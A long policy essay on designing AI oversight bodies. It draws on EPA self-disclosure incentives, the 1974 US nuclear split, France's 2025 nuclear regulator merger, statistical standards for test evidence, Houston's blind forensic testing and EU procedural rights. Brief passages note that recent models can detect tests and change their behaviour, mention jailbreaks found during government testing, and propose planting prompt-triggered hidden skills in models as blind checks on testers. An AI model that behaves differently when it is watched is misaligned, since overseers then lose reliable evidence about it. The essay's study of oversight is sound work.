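The Audit Policy is still in force. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, EPA received 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering violations at 957 facilities, according to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026). So some companies do report violations to an agency that can fine them, but nobody knows how many other violations companies found and did not report.

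Companies' reasons to report may be getting weaker. On 5 December 2025, Craig Pritzlaff, the acting head of EPA's enforcement office, issued a memo setting out a "compliance first" approach (Fish and Walkley, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*, 2026). E&E News' *Trump EPA preaches ‘compliance first.’ Does that mean enforcement last?* reports that the memo tells staff to seek quick compliance before turning to tough enforcement, and to get approval from top leadership. K&L Gates' *Navigating EPAs New Enforcement Playbook* (2026) notes that the memo did not change the penalty policies or give companies a new legal privilege for their audits. J. Michael Showalter, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus*, said EPA's enforcement office had always emphasized compliance.

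The enforcement figures are also disputed. EPA counted nearly 8,300 inspections and 2,127 completed civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most cases in nine years. Former officials credited the Biden administration, according to Bogardus (2026) in *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found in *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* that EPA completed historically few court cases in 2025 and that its more numerous administrative cases brought much lower penalties.

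Both counts could be right, because a large total can consist mostly of small cases. But if typical fines have fallen, the economic model predicts fewer confessions. In the earlier example, if the full fine fell from $100 million to $25 million and p stayed at 40%, the most a company would pay to confess would fall from $40 million to $10 million. The memo came out after the fiscal year ended, so the 538 disclosures can't show any effect it has had.

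### What a developer would show a tester

Similar reasoning applies to a developer deciding what to show a voluntary tester. The example below uses invented numbers and is not part of Kaplow and Shavell's model.

Suppose a developer knows of a weak safeguard, and the tester's help in fixing it would be worth $2 million. If the developer tells the tester, there is a probability q that the information reaches an enforcer, which would then impose a $50 million penalty. The developer shares the information if q × $50 million is less than $2 million, so q has to be below 4%. A separate testing institute might achieve that if strict limits on the use of its findings kept them from the enforcer. In a combined body without such limits, q is close to 100%, so the developer does not share the information.

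So far, the calculation assumes that silence is safe. But an enforcer with good inspectors may find the weakness anyway, with probability p, and impose the full fine, F. If the developer shares the information and it reaches the enforcer, the developer pays the reduced penalty, r, instead of running that risk. It therefore shares if:

benefit > q × (r − p × F)

When r is higher than p × F, the developer wants to keep the information from the enforcer, and it shares more if q is lower. The developer would rather the enforcer knew when r is lower than p × F. The benefit can be negative, for example if revealing a fault would delay a profitable launch.

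The table compares three arrangements, each with a full fine of $100 million.

| Arrangement | q | p | r | Does the developer share a finding if doing so gains it $2 million? | And if doing so costs it $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tester, little inspection | 1% | 5% | $50 million | Yes | No |
| Combined body, little inspection, small discount | 100% | 5% | $50 million | No | No |
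| Combined body, strong inspection, large discount | 100% | 40% | $10 million | Yes | Yes |

With these numbers, a separate tester learns only what the developer gains by sharing, though that may be a lot, as OpenAI's cooperation with the British institute suggests. A combined body can also learn what the developer would rather hide, but only if it has enough inspectors to make silence risky and offers a discount on fines that developers trust. If it lacks these, it learns less than the separate tester. The EU's AI Office may be in that position now, because it has few technical staff and offers no fixed discount for confessing in its compliance dialogues.

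A government could also get both kinds of information from two separate bodies. Developers would take some problems to the tester for help and report others to an enforcer that has strong inspectors and a published policy of reducing fines for firms that report their own violations. EPA's experience shows that companies will report to an enforcer on the right terms, but not whether the same agency should test AI models.

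Raising p, the probability of detecting a violation, would be harder in AI than in pollution control, where an inspector can visit a factory and sample its waste water without the company's help. Until an AI regulator has its own sources of evidence, companies will probably be more candid if separate bodies handle testing and enforcement.

### What the model leaves out

Developers often fear other consequences more than fines. If reporting a violation can lead to an order like the one that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026, r has to include the lost sales, and even a complete waiver of fines may not be enough to persuade a developer to report. Civil suits also discourage reporting, because a regulator's decision to reduce a fine doesn't stop people harmed by a model from suing, and the developer's written report could help them win.

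The risk of leaks can discourage companies from sharing information with the tester, even if the tester never tells the enforcer anything. Concern for reputation can encourage disclosure, because customers may trust a company more if it admits problems early, especially if they expect to hear about them eventually.

The model also treats each decision as a single event, though a developer that releases several new AI models a year deals with the same officials repeatedly. Toffel and Short found that EPA inspected firms less often after they disclosed violations, which would be a further reward for confessing. But a former EPA lawyer told them that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag". One inspector agreed that a company that makes one mistake is probably making others, while another said that a disclosure would make her less suspicious. A developer that expected suspicion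 might keep quiet even if offered a large discount, and other developers would watch how officials treated the first one to confess.

Finally, a company can report only the problems it knows about. Unless OpenAI's own staff had already found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, a discount on fines could not have led the company to report it before the British testers found it.

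## Nuclear safety: the American split of 1974 and the French merger of 2025

Finding problems that companies have missed takes experts, and governments have argued for decades about where nuclear safety experts should work. In 1974 the US Congress split up an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 2025 France merged its nuclear regulator with the institute that gave it technical advice. The split and the merger dealt with different conflicts and left the two countries with fairly similar regulators.

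### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth, according to *History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

The leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were also responsible for getting reactors built, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they made a lenient decision because of the evidence or because they wanted the industry to succeed.

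The most damaging dispute concerned emergency cooling. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. When researchers in Idaho tested a small model around the end of 1970, most of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The AEC fairly replied that the model differed too much from a real reactor to prove that the system would fail, but this also meant that nobody had shown it would work.

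Critics challenged the interim safety criteria that the AEC issued in 1971, and the agency held public hearings on them from January 1972 to July 1973. Researchers from AEC laboratories in Idaho and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, testified that the computer models behind the criteria weren't good enough. The AEC division that funded their safety research also developed new reactors, and its main interest was a type called the breeder. Researchers complained that the division neglected their safety work and restricted their contact with the AEC's regulatory staff. The agency's promotional side could therefore influence which dangers researchers studied and who heard about the results, well before anyone made a decision about a reactor.

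In December 1973 the AEC tightened its criteria for emergency cooling, including by lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel. Its chair, Dixy Lee Ray, had already moved safety research out of the reactor development division. In September 1974 a safety expert in Idaho publicly resigned and made serious accusations against the agency. Larger tests later suggested that emergency cooling would work better than the doubters had feared. By then the AEC no longer existed, partly because few people trusted its assurances, including those that may have been correct.

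### Where American research went

According to the NRC's account of its first 50 years, Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in 1974 after widespread criticism of the AEC's two roles. The act created the NRC as an independent five-member commission whose only job was regulating civilian nuclear activities. A new Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's laboratories and its work on weapons and new reactors. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

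Congress gave the NRC its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research rather than leaving all nuclear research with the new energy agency. The office could do research itself or pay others to do it. Without it, the NRC would have had to rely on data from reactor manufacturers or from the energy agency, which wanted new reactors to succeed. Congress expected the NRC to check safety claims and leave reactor design to others.

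The NRC did not get the AEC's laboratories, so it hired them to do research. Many of the same scientists kept studying the same problems, but a regulator now chose the questions, paid for the work and received the results directly.

The 1974 split did not immediately remove the AEC's influence, since most of the NRC's first staff came from the old agency. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived at the NRC.

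### France's separate experts

Until 2025 France had a nuclear regulator, ASN, and a separate institute, IRSN. ASN was independent of ministers and made the decisions, such as whether a reactor could restart. IRSN did research and gave ASN expert opinions. About 300 cases a year needed such advice, according to *Adapter la sûreté nucléaire aux enjeux de notre décennie* (2024), the French Senate's summary of the merger bill. The two bodies consulted each other constantly, but IRSN's experts didn't work for ASN.

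In early 2023, to general surprise, the government proposed merging them through a bill meant to speed up nuclear construction. The lower house, the Assemblée nationale, voted the merger down. OPECST, a parliamentary office that studies science and technology, then examined the question, and its July report contributed to a new bill in December. Parliament passed this bill on 9 April 2024, creating a single authority, ASNR, from 1 January 2025. About 1,600 IRSN employees were due to move there, and around 180 others to the armed forces ministry or the atomic energy commission, a research body.

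The French government wanted the merger largely to speed up decisions. France planned to build six large reactors and was studying eight more. It also wanted to keep existing reactors running beyond 50 or even 60 years, and several start-ups were designing small ones. The Sénat accepted that friction between ASN and IRSN, and their different priorities, were delaying decisions, though its summary includes no estimate of the delay.

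Another reason for the merger was that nuclear safety experts are scarce, and two bodies had to compete for them or spread them thinly. A single authority could run one crisis center and give start-ups one point of contact. In a committee debate at the Assemblée nationale, a supporter of the merger pointed out that IRSN, which answered to the government, would become part of an independent authority. Joining a regulator can therefore make experts more independent of ministers but less independent of the regulator.

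### Opposition to the merger

IRSN's works council, which represented its employees, unanimously opposed the draft decrees for the merger, according to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. A branch of the CGT, a trade union, argued in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. Lorino (2024), in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, asked whether the reform put fast decisions ahead of safety and would reverse a long effort to open nuclear governance to the public.

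The Sénat supported the merger but took the first of these worries seriously. It saw a danger that experts might adjust their conclusions to suit a decision their superiors already favored, or that officials might follow the experts too closely when they also have to consider matters such as the country's electricity supply. The Sénat also reported that uncertainty about the bill had already caused some staff to leave, although the reform was meant to make better use of scarce experts.

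Unlike the AEC, the merged French regulator doesn't have the job of promoting nuclear power. But the full title of the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2024-450* (2024) describes the reform as a response to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. The Sénat also hoped that a unified authority would have more influence abroad and so give French companies a competitive advantage. Even when an authority's formal mission is purely protective, its staff can still know that the government created it to help an industry move faster.

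### Keeping opinions apart from decisions

The government's original bill required ASNR to separate expert advice from decision-making only in cases that went to its five-member board, about 30 a year. The Sénat extended the rule to all cases that needed expert advice, including the restart of nuclear plants. The final law kept the separation, with some changes to the wording, and left the details to ASNR's internal rules.

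ASNR's *Décision n° 2025-DC-005* (2025) separates the staff who prepare a decision from the experts who advise them. When an operator asks to modify a reactor, for example, a team of case officers handles the request and prepares the decision. If the team needs expert advice from inside ASNR, its coordinator discusses the questions with the leader of an expert team and sends a written request. Nobody can serve on both teams. The manager who approves the experts' final opinion must not have worked on the case or supervised it, and must not be likely to sign the decision.

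Experts who see an important danger can ask for a request to be made, or start work without one after talking to the other managers concerned. The AEC's researchers would have welcomed this rule. If necessary, for example in a safety emergency, the person responsible for a decision can inform both teams and act before the experts finish.

ASNR must publish each expert opinion that precedes a decision, apart from secrets protected by law. It normally does so on the same day as the decision, though the board can choose to publish earlier. Outsiders can then see whether officials followed the advice, but usually too late to influence the decision. Officials also don't have to explain themselves while they are still deciding.

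Like IRSN before it, ASNR does joint research with nuclear companies. It also regulates these companies, so officials who sign the research contracts on its behalf can't take part in reviews, expert assessments or inspections of the companies involved.

### A dispute about people and departments

The separation between expert and case officer applies case by case, so an engineer can be an expert on one file and a case officer on the next. At a hearing recorded in OPECST's *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur* (2025), Maxime Laisney, a member of the Assemblée nationale, doubted that people could keep switching between the two roles. He also thought operators might speak less openly to a case officer than to an expert, and asked for separate departments with separate chains of command.

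ASNR's chair, Pierre-Marie Abadie, refused. He said that the two kinds of work need engineers with the same skills, and that some specialties have too few people to divide, such as the group that studies how human behavior and organization affect safety. He also feared creating separate groups that would communicate only through formal procedures.

Board member Stéphanie Guénot Bresson answered the point about candor. She said that board members had asked operators about mixed visiting teams and found them not at all worried. Case officers had attended operators' technical meetings with experts even before the merger, which suggests that the old separation gave operators less privacy than Laisney assumed. The operators' answers are weaker evidence, since few companies would tell their regulator that they planned to be less frank with it. ASNR's rules also require the case coordinator and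 the expert team's leader to inform each other of their contacts with operators, so an operator can't assume that a remark to an expert will stay with that expert.

Staff representatives from the private-law workforce, about three-quarters of the total, gave the internal rules an unfavorable opinion, though they approved of the changes since the first draft. Unions representing civil servants declined to give an opinion because they worried about their members' future share of the jobs.

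In July 2026, 18 months after it opened, ASNR reorganized its technical departments. Under its *Décision n° 2026-DC-051* (2026), a technical director approves expert opinions, while deputy directors general and a chief inspector approve decisions. Two departments work mainly on expertise and research. Others combine expert advice with case review. The service for nuclear fuel plants, for example, has one office that reviews cases and two that supply expert advice. The expert and the case officer on a single file could therefore share a head of service, even though different senior managers approve their work. All ultimately answer to the same director general.

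### What has happened since

ASNR kept working through the merger. It had a single crisis center from the start, and its *Report on the state of nuclear safety and radiation protection in France* describes it as "fully operational". It has 325 inspectors and had a budget of €380 million in 2025, according to slides from ASNR (2025).

The merger hasn't protected ASNR's budget. *Avis n° 2026-AV-026* (2026) reports that plans for 2026 to 2028 cut about €30 million from the €135 million a year the authority had for non-staff costs. Much of the cut falls on its core work, especially research. The authority lost six research posts in the merger and faced a cut of ten more jobs in 2027 and 2028. It asked the government to reverse both. ASNR has an interest in making its budget look inadequate, but the cuts fit badly with a reform that was meant to make better use of scarce experts. Separate bodies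 can lose money too, so this isn't strong evidence against combining them, but it does show that a merger can't replace spending on technical staff.

ASNR has continued to publish expert opinions. It posted monthly lists of them for January to April 2025 (ASNR, 2025), and in a June 2026 statement published by ANCCLI (2026), an association of local nuclear information committees, it said that it published its opinions systematically. Opinions that don't lead to a decision are easier to delay, because no decision triggers their release. At the January 2025 hearing, several members of parliament asked for a fixed deadline for publishing these opinions, but Abadie preferred to leave the timing to internal procedures.

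It isn't clear whether decisions have become faster. *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions* (Gupta, 2026), an account of the first year by ASNR's director general, names controlling the length of reviews as an aim but gives no figures. It also describes the heavy extra work the merger caused for support staff. The ethics commission, which advises on conflicts of interest, began work only in December 2025, when the authority was almost a year old.

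Outside scrutiny of the merger is still limited. By February 2026 parliament had received two of the three reports that the 2024 law required, according to a list from the Assemblée nationale. The missing report concerned the protection of national interests in the nuclear field. The Cour des comptes, France's national auditor, does not seem to have published an audit of the merger. ASNR was due to give parliament a second report on the reform in 2026, and foreign regulators will review the authority in 2027. Nobody outside ASNR has yet shown whether its experts write different opinions now that they work for the body that makes the decisions.

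### Two separate choices

| Body | Does it promote nuclear power? | Are its experts and decision-makers in one body? |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, until 1975 | Yes | Yes, though the promotional side controlled much of the safety research |
| NRC, since 1975 | No | Yes, with much of the research done under contract |
| ASN and IRSN, until 2025 | No | Mostly not |
| ASNR, since 2025 | No | Yes, with different people for each case |

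In 1974, Congress took the job of promoting nuclear power away from the regulator and made sure that the regulator kept experts. France's regulator already had no role in promoting nuclear power when the 2025 merger moved the experts into it. The American split is therefore a good argument for keeping both AI testers and enforcers away from officials whose success depends on the industry's growth. People sometimes also use it to argue for keeping testers out of an enforcement agency, but it supports that poorly because the American regulator kept its experts.

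The AEC's history also suggests where problems may arise in an AI body that both promotes innovation and tests for risk. The American center does both, as does the EU's AI Office, which also has enforcement powers. A minister who wants good news about AI may be able to get it without altering a test result, by controlling the testers' budget, choosing which dangers they study or stopping them from speaking directly to the people who decide. A separate budget for testing and a right to publish would help prevent this, whether or not the body can issue fines.

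The French rules address the other conflict, and a combined AI body could copy parts of them. One manager could approve the test report and another the order to the developer, and the body could publish both documents together after removing dangerous details. That would make it harder to adjust a finding to fit a decision, but it would do little for a developer that fears punishment for what it tells the testers.

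## When a test result is strong enough to support a binding order

The French rules keep an expert opinion independent of the decision that follows it, but an independent opinion can still be too weak to support that decision. A tester who warns a developer about a possible weakness doesn't need much proof, because the developer's engineers can check the claim and will lose only a few hours if it is wrong. If an official uses the same finding to take a model off the market, the developer may lose many millions of dollars, and its lawyers and scientists will look for every flaw in the test.

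### What a developer could attack

Anyone challenging an order would first target the number of tasks. Experts have to write realistic tasks and check the answers, which is slow and expensive, so a test of dangerous skills may contain only a few dozen. The British institute ran GPT-5.5 on its 32-step network attack just ten times.

Scores also depend on the test conditions. A model that fails with a short instruction may succeed with a better prompt, software tools, more time or several tries. Two careful laboratories can therefore get different scores from the same model. A law that refers to a success rate without specifying these conditions leaves room for dispute over which score counts.

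If test questions leaked into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorized answers rather than skill. Testers keep their tasks secret to prevent such leaks and to avoid helping criminals, who could use a list of weapons tasks. But secrecy also makes it harder for anyone else to find mistakes in the tasks, and a faulty task may count against a developer who can't see and contest the evidence. The British institute's cyber test in July 2026 contained several such mistakes.

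Developers also change their models and safeguards often. An order has to cover the version on sale, which may differ from the version the testers had. The institute couldn't confirm OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5 because the institute's copy had a configuration fault. Finally, as Rost notes, recent models can detect that they are in a test and adjust their behavior, and full access to a model's internals doesn't solve the problem.

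### Twenty-six out of forty

Suppose a law lets an agency restrict any model that succeeds on more than 50% of dangerous hacking tasks. Testers give a model 40 tasks and it completes 26, or 65%. Those 40 tasks are only a sample, and the model might have completed 22 or 30 out of another 40 of the same kind, so the agency has to show that luck doesn't explain the result.

The usual tool is a 95% confidence interval. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. The simplest formula is:

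score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

A result of 26 out of 40 is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50.2% to 79.8%. The whole interval is above 50%, so the agency has proved its case.

Statisticians generally prefer another formula, the Wilson interval, for small samples. It runs from about 49.5% to 77.9%, which includes 50%, so the agency has not proved its case.

The two formulas estimate chance variation differently. The simple one uses the variation expected of a model whose true rate is 65%, which is about 7.5 percentage points on 40 tasks. The score is 15 points above the threshold, or 1.99 times that variation, just over the required 1.96. The Wilson formula uses the variation expected of a model whose true rate is exactly 50%, which is about 7.9 points. Fifteen points is only 1.90 times that, which is below the requirement. An agency that chose its formula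 after seeing the score could therefore decide whether the score met the requirement.

A larger test mostly removes the problem.

| Result | Simple interval | Wilson interval | Proven to be above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 of 40 | 50.2% to 79.8% | 49.5% to 77.9% | Depends on the formula |
| 104 of 160 | 57.6% to 72.4% | 57.3% to 72.0% | Yes |

The 160 tasks have to be substantially different, though. If testers wrote four small variations on each of 40 tasks, and the model usually passed or failed all four together, the testers would learn little more than they did from the original 40.

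A legislature could avoid the sampling problem by applying the rule to one official list of 40 tasks. The model's 26 successes would then exceed the threshold, though the count could still vary between runs. But developers could train their models to refuse just those tasks, and officials would soon learn very little about danger from the score.

Recent research offers several ways to choose a statistical method, but no single standard. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package for small AI tests that selects its default formulas by simulating how well each performs. It also favors testing two systems on the same items, which cancels out much of the noise. An agency could check a repair this way by running the old and new safeguards against the same attacks.

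*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for certification decisions and analyzes sets of 551 and 599 medical cases. The choice of formula matters much less at that size. With 551 cases and a score of 65%, the lower ends of the intervals from the two formulas would be within a tenth of a percentage point of each other.

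For trials that compare people working with and without AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter standard for new claims about cause and effect. The probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance alone must be below 0.5%, instead of the usual 5%. A model with a true success rate of 50% would complete 26 or more of 40 tasks about 4% of the time. The agency would need at least 29 successes to get that probability below 0.5%.

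Even a score well above the requirement can be misleading if results vary a lot. In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026), a system that estimates free space on cargo decks scored 83% against a requirement of 70%. When the researchers used an index from manufacturing to account for variability, the system only just met the minimum.

### A failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a test network, it has the skill to do so, unless it already had the answer or the testers scored it wrongly. One success in ten attempts was enough to establish this for GPT-5.5, but it left the model's success rate uncertain, with a Wilson interval from about 2% to 40%. A law that applies when a model *can* do something dangerous is therefore much easier to enforce than one that applies when it does so reliably.

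A model may fail a task only because the testers used a poor prompt or stopped too soon. Even with perfect testing, a model that succeeds 7% of the time would fail every task in a 40-task test about one time in 18. As a rule of thumb, if a model never succeeds in *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites an aviation standard of one in a billion, which would take about three billion attempts.

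Failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that a model's safeguards are secure. The British testers needed six hours to find one in GPT-5.5. If they had stopped after five, they would have had none to report, but criminals can keep trying for months.

An agency that wants to restrict a model can therefore rely on a dangerous act that testers saw the model perform, which is stronger evidence than a test that found no danger. A licensing system that requires proof of safety has to rely largely on the weaker kind. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would face this harder task, because they would have to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The British institute's refusal to call any system safe also looks sensible, since a test can miss dangers that exist.

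Officials also need to know how much risk the law allows. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and that almost all current standards cover how companies build and manage systems rather than what those systems must be shown to achieve. It argues that the public should set the rates through a formal process, since engineers can measure a risk but have no special authority to decide that it is acceptable. Until someone sets these rates, a developer can accept every number in a test report and still dispute that the model is too dangerous.

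### Precautions, restrictions and fines

Officials don't need the same level of proof for every decision. Suppose a two-week pause would cost a developer and its customers $50 million, whether or not the danger is real, and would prevent $500 million of damage if it is. (The figures are invented.) If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the pause is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × $500 million > $50 million

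That is true whenever *p* is above 10%. Someone who began with no view about the model's success rate would conclude from 26 successes in 40 that the true rate had about a 97% chance of exceeding 50%. This is more than enough to justify a pause, even though the same result fails the Wilson test. The 97% accounts only for luck, so the agency would still have to consider whether the tasks were realistic and whether the testers had the right version.

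A lasting restriction should need a stronger case than a temporary pause, partly because the agency can use the pause to build one. It can test the system on another 120 tasks, ask a second team to repeat the work and hear the developer's objections. If it does none of this, the original 26 successes are a poor reason to continue the restriction.

A fine usually depends on the developer's conduct, which a test of the model can't prove. The exception would be a law that punished the sale of any model above the threshold, regardless of what the seller knew. The case would then depend mostly on the measurement, which would have to be very reliable.

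| Decision | What the agency should have | Are 26 successes in 40 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Short pause | A credible sign of serious danger in the version on sale | Yes, if the tasks are sound |
| Lasting restriction | A clear result by a method fixed in advance, repeated by a second team | No, though 104 of 160 might be |
| Fine | Proof that the developer broke a rule | Rarely |

Temporary orders, such as the 90-day ones in the FRONTIER Act, can become permanent through renewal. Congress could require better evidence for each renewal than for the order before it.

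### Getting the same answer twice

After the British institute's July accident, the institute and Anthropic published matching counts of the runs in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. The agreement is useful, but both counts came from the same runs. To show the result is reproducible, another laboratory would have to repeat the test with the same model version, tools and instructions. A third team could then vary those conditions to see how much the result depended on them.

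Public and private bodies can also divide the work of testing. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems in high-risk industries and split the work into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical AI tests, which could require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. They did not measure which systems worked best.

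An AI testing institute could develop the test and collect the evidence, then leave a regulator or court to judge whether the evidence was strong enough to support a binding order. The institute would have to write reports that the regulator or court could evaluate, a duty that crime laboratories also have and that many have performed badly.

### Taking laboratories away from the police

In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* found that many laboratory reports gave little more than a result. A report might identify plant material as marijuana without describing the method or mentioning any uncertainty. The academy wanted every report to cover methods, results, conclusions and the size of any uncertainty. It also called for mandatory accreditation and noted that laboratories did not always follow ISO 17025, the existing international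 standard for testing laboratories.

The report's fourth recommendation was to remove all public forensic laboratories from the administrative control of police and prosecutors. The reason given was that scientists answering a question in a particular case sometimes face pressure to give up proper methods for speed. Congress was supposed to pay for the change through a new national institute, but it never created the institute.

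In 2014, the independent Houston Forensic Science Center took over the Houston police department's crime laboratory. Local and national news reports in the 2000s had called the laboratory the worst in the country. The building leaked, and some underqualified employees had lied about their credentials, according to the Texas Observer's *How Peter Stout Turned Around Houston's Crime Lab* (2022). The center is a public corporation with its own board, but it still works mainly for the Houston police, and its findings can help send people to prison.

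Houston's reform keeps enforcers from managing the scientists but still lets them have the findings, whereas American aviation keeps pilots' reports away from enforcers. Houston's example supports protecting AI testers' independence even when regulators may use their results. It offers little evidence about whether developers would be candid, because suspects don't choose whether the laboratory examines their bullets.

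### Testing the testers

Accredited laboratories must regularly test their analysts' proficiency, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. In 2015 the Houston center began mixing fake cases in with real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team invents suspects with an online name generator, fires guns that the police were going to destroy, and delivers the evidence through the police property room. By the end of 2018 the team had submitted 973 samples. Analysts had completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests.

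*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports results for bullets and cartridge cases from December 2015 to June 2021. In 529 comparisons, the quality team knew whether the two items came from the same gun. Examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 comparisons (43%). (The paper gives 40.3%, apparently because its total includes 29 items that were unfit for comparison.) They answered "inconclusive" for 74% of the pairs from different guns and 31% of the pairs from the same gun.

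This is a good record, but only 143 pairs could have produced a false match, the most dangerous error for a defendant. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a true error rate of about 2% would be consistent with no errors in 143 comparisons. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because many comparisons came from the same cases and only 11 examiners took part. The quality team had deliberately made some of the evidence difficult, so many of the inconclusive answers were reasonable.

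Whether "inconclusive" should count as a correct answer is disputed. The statistician Maria Cuellar, who helped review 28 studies of forensic methods, says in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) that a student would not get credit for that answer in an exam. An AI testing institute should be free to call a result inconclusive, because otherwise its staff would have to guess. But it should publish how often it does so, and developers should not be able to present an inconclusive result as a pass.

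Three of the 11 firearms examiners sometimes spotted the fake evidence, once because a gun smelled too old. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, the center's head, Peter Stout, and others, found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to say "inconclusive" when they knew they were looking at a test, according to Undark. If that is right, tests that people recognize can misrepresent how they ordinarily work. But the journal is investigating concerns about the paper, and Stout cautions that results from so few examiners might not apply elsewhere.

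The center has also had serious failures. In 2017 it disclosed problems in 65 of one crime scene investigator's cases, including 26 homicides, and said that evidence had been misplaced in eight instances (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2017). In 2024 prosecutors issued 392 notices about the work of an analyst the center had dismissed (KPRC 2, *Nearly 400 cases in Houston flagged due to forensic failures*, 2024). The center told ABC13 that it had dismissed the analyst partly over errors in a proficiency test. Independence did not prevent these failures, but Texas law required the center to disclose errors to a state commission, which gave outsiders a chance to learn of them.

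It is hard to say how much of Houston's improvement came from separation. The center also got new leaders and a quality team, and there are no blind test results from the police laboratory for comparison. Six of the 11 firearms examiners had trained at that laboratory, and Neuman and colleagues found that where examiners had trained made no significant difference to their results. A well-run police laboratory might have carried out the same tests, though its commanders would have had less reason to publish the results.

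An AI testing institute could copy the fake cases whether or not it had enforcement powers. A quality team could train a small model to have a dangerous skill that appears only with the right prompt, then send it to the testers as an ordinary job. Other models in the queue would lack the skill. Over a year, the institute would learn how often its staff missed real dangers or reported false ones. A court could then use those error rates to decide how much weight to give a finding of "no dangerous ability". *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that Houston built its program without a substantial budget increase, but warns that smaller laboratories without a quality division would struggle to copy it.

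Supporting legal decisions also takes staff time, though perhaps less time in court than AI testers might fear. According to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), the center's analysts spent 977 hours in court in 2025, about half of one full-time job, including 793 hours waiting to testify. Laboratory work causes more delay. Alcohol results took an average of 30 days that year, but results for other drugs took about 280. An AI institute that took 280 days to complete a test would often be reporting on a model the developer had already replaced.

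## What developers can demand and contest before a binding decision

A test can go wrong in ways that only the developer would notice. When the British institute tried to check OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5, its copy of the model had a configuration fault. Suppose a regulator had used that copy, seen the jailbreak still working and blocked the launch. OpenAI's engineers might have found the fault quickly, but only if the regulator had shown them enough of the test before making its decision.

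European and American lawyers broadly agree on what fair procedure requires in such a case. The regulator should:

- tell OpenAI that it is considering an order, and which rule and model version the order concerns;
- explain why the test result justifies the order;
- let OpenAI see the evidence;
- give it time to reply, and consider the reply;
- leave the decision to someone who has not already made up their mind; and
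- accept review by a court.

In an emergency, the regulator can act first and hear the company afterwards.

### The EU's procedure

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a right to good administration. EU bodies must act impartially, hear people before taking a measure that would harm them, let them see their file, and give reasons for their decisions. The AI Act adds more specific rules, which differ for orders and fines.

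The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives AI developers facing an order the same rights that companies have under Article 18 of a 2019 EU law on product inspections. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing the measure. If the danger is too urgent for that, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

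Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. Under the August regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages excluding annexes of evidence. It can't see the Commission's file until it receives the findings, so it may have only three weeks to study the evidence, repeat a disputed test and write its answer. The Commission can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons.

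The developer receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A few of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read nearly the whole file without redactions, but they can't tell the developer what the redacted parts contain. Even they have no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel. If the AI Office's testers wrote a memo doubting their result, the developer might never see it. The French nuclear authority, by contrast, has to publish the expert opinion behind each decision.

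The regulation is also more detailed than the AI Act about what testers can demand. This can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. A developer whose staff use a less restricted version of a model would therefore find it hard to refuse the office that version. The developer can object that an outside tester isn't independent, for example because the tester recently worked for a rival. But the Commission can dismiss the tester on that ground only if the developer proves it "manifestly and unequivocally".

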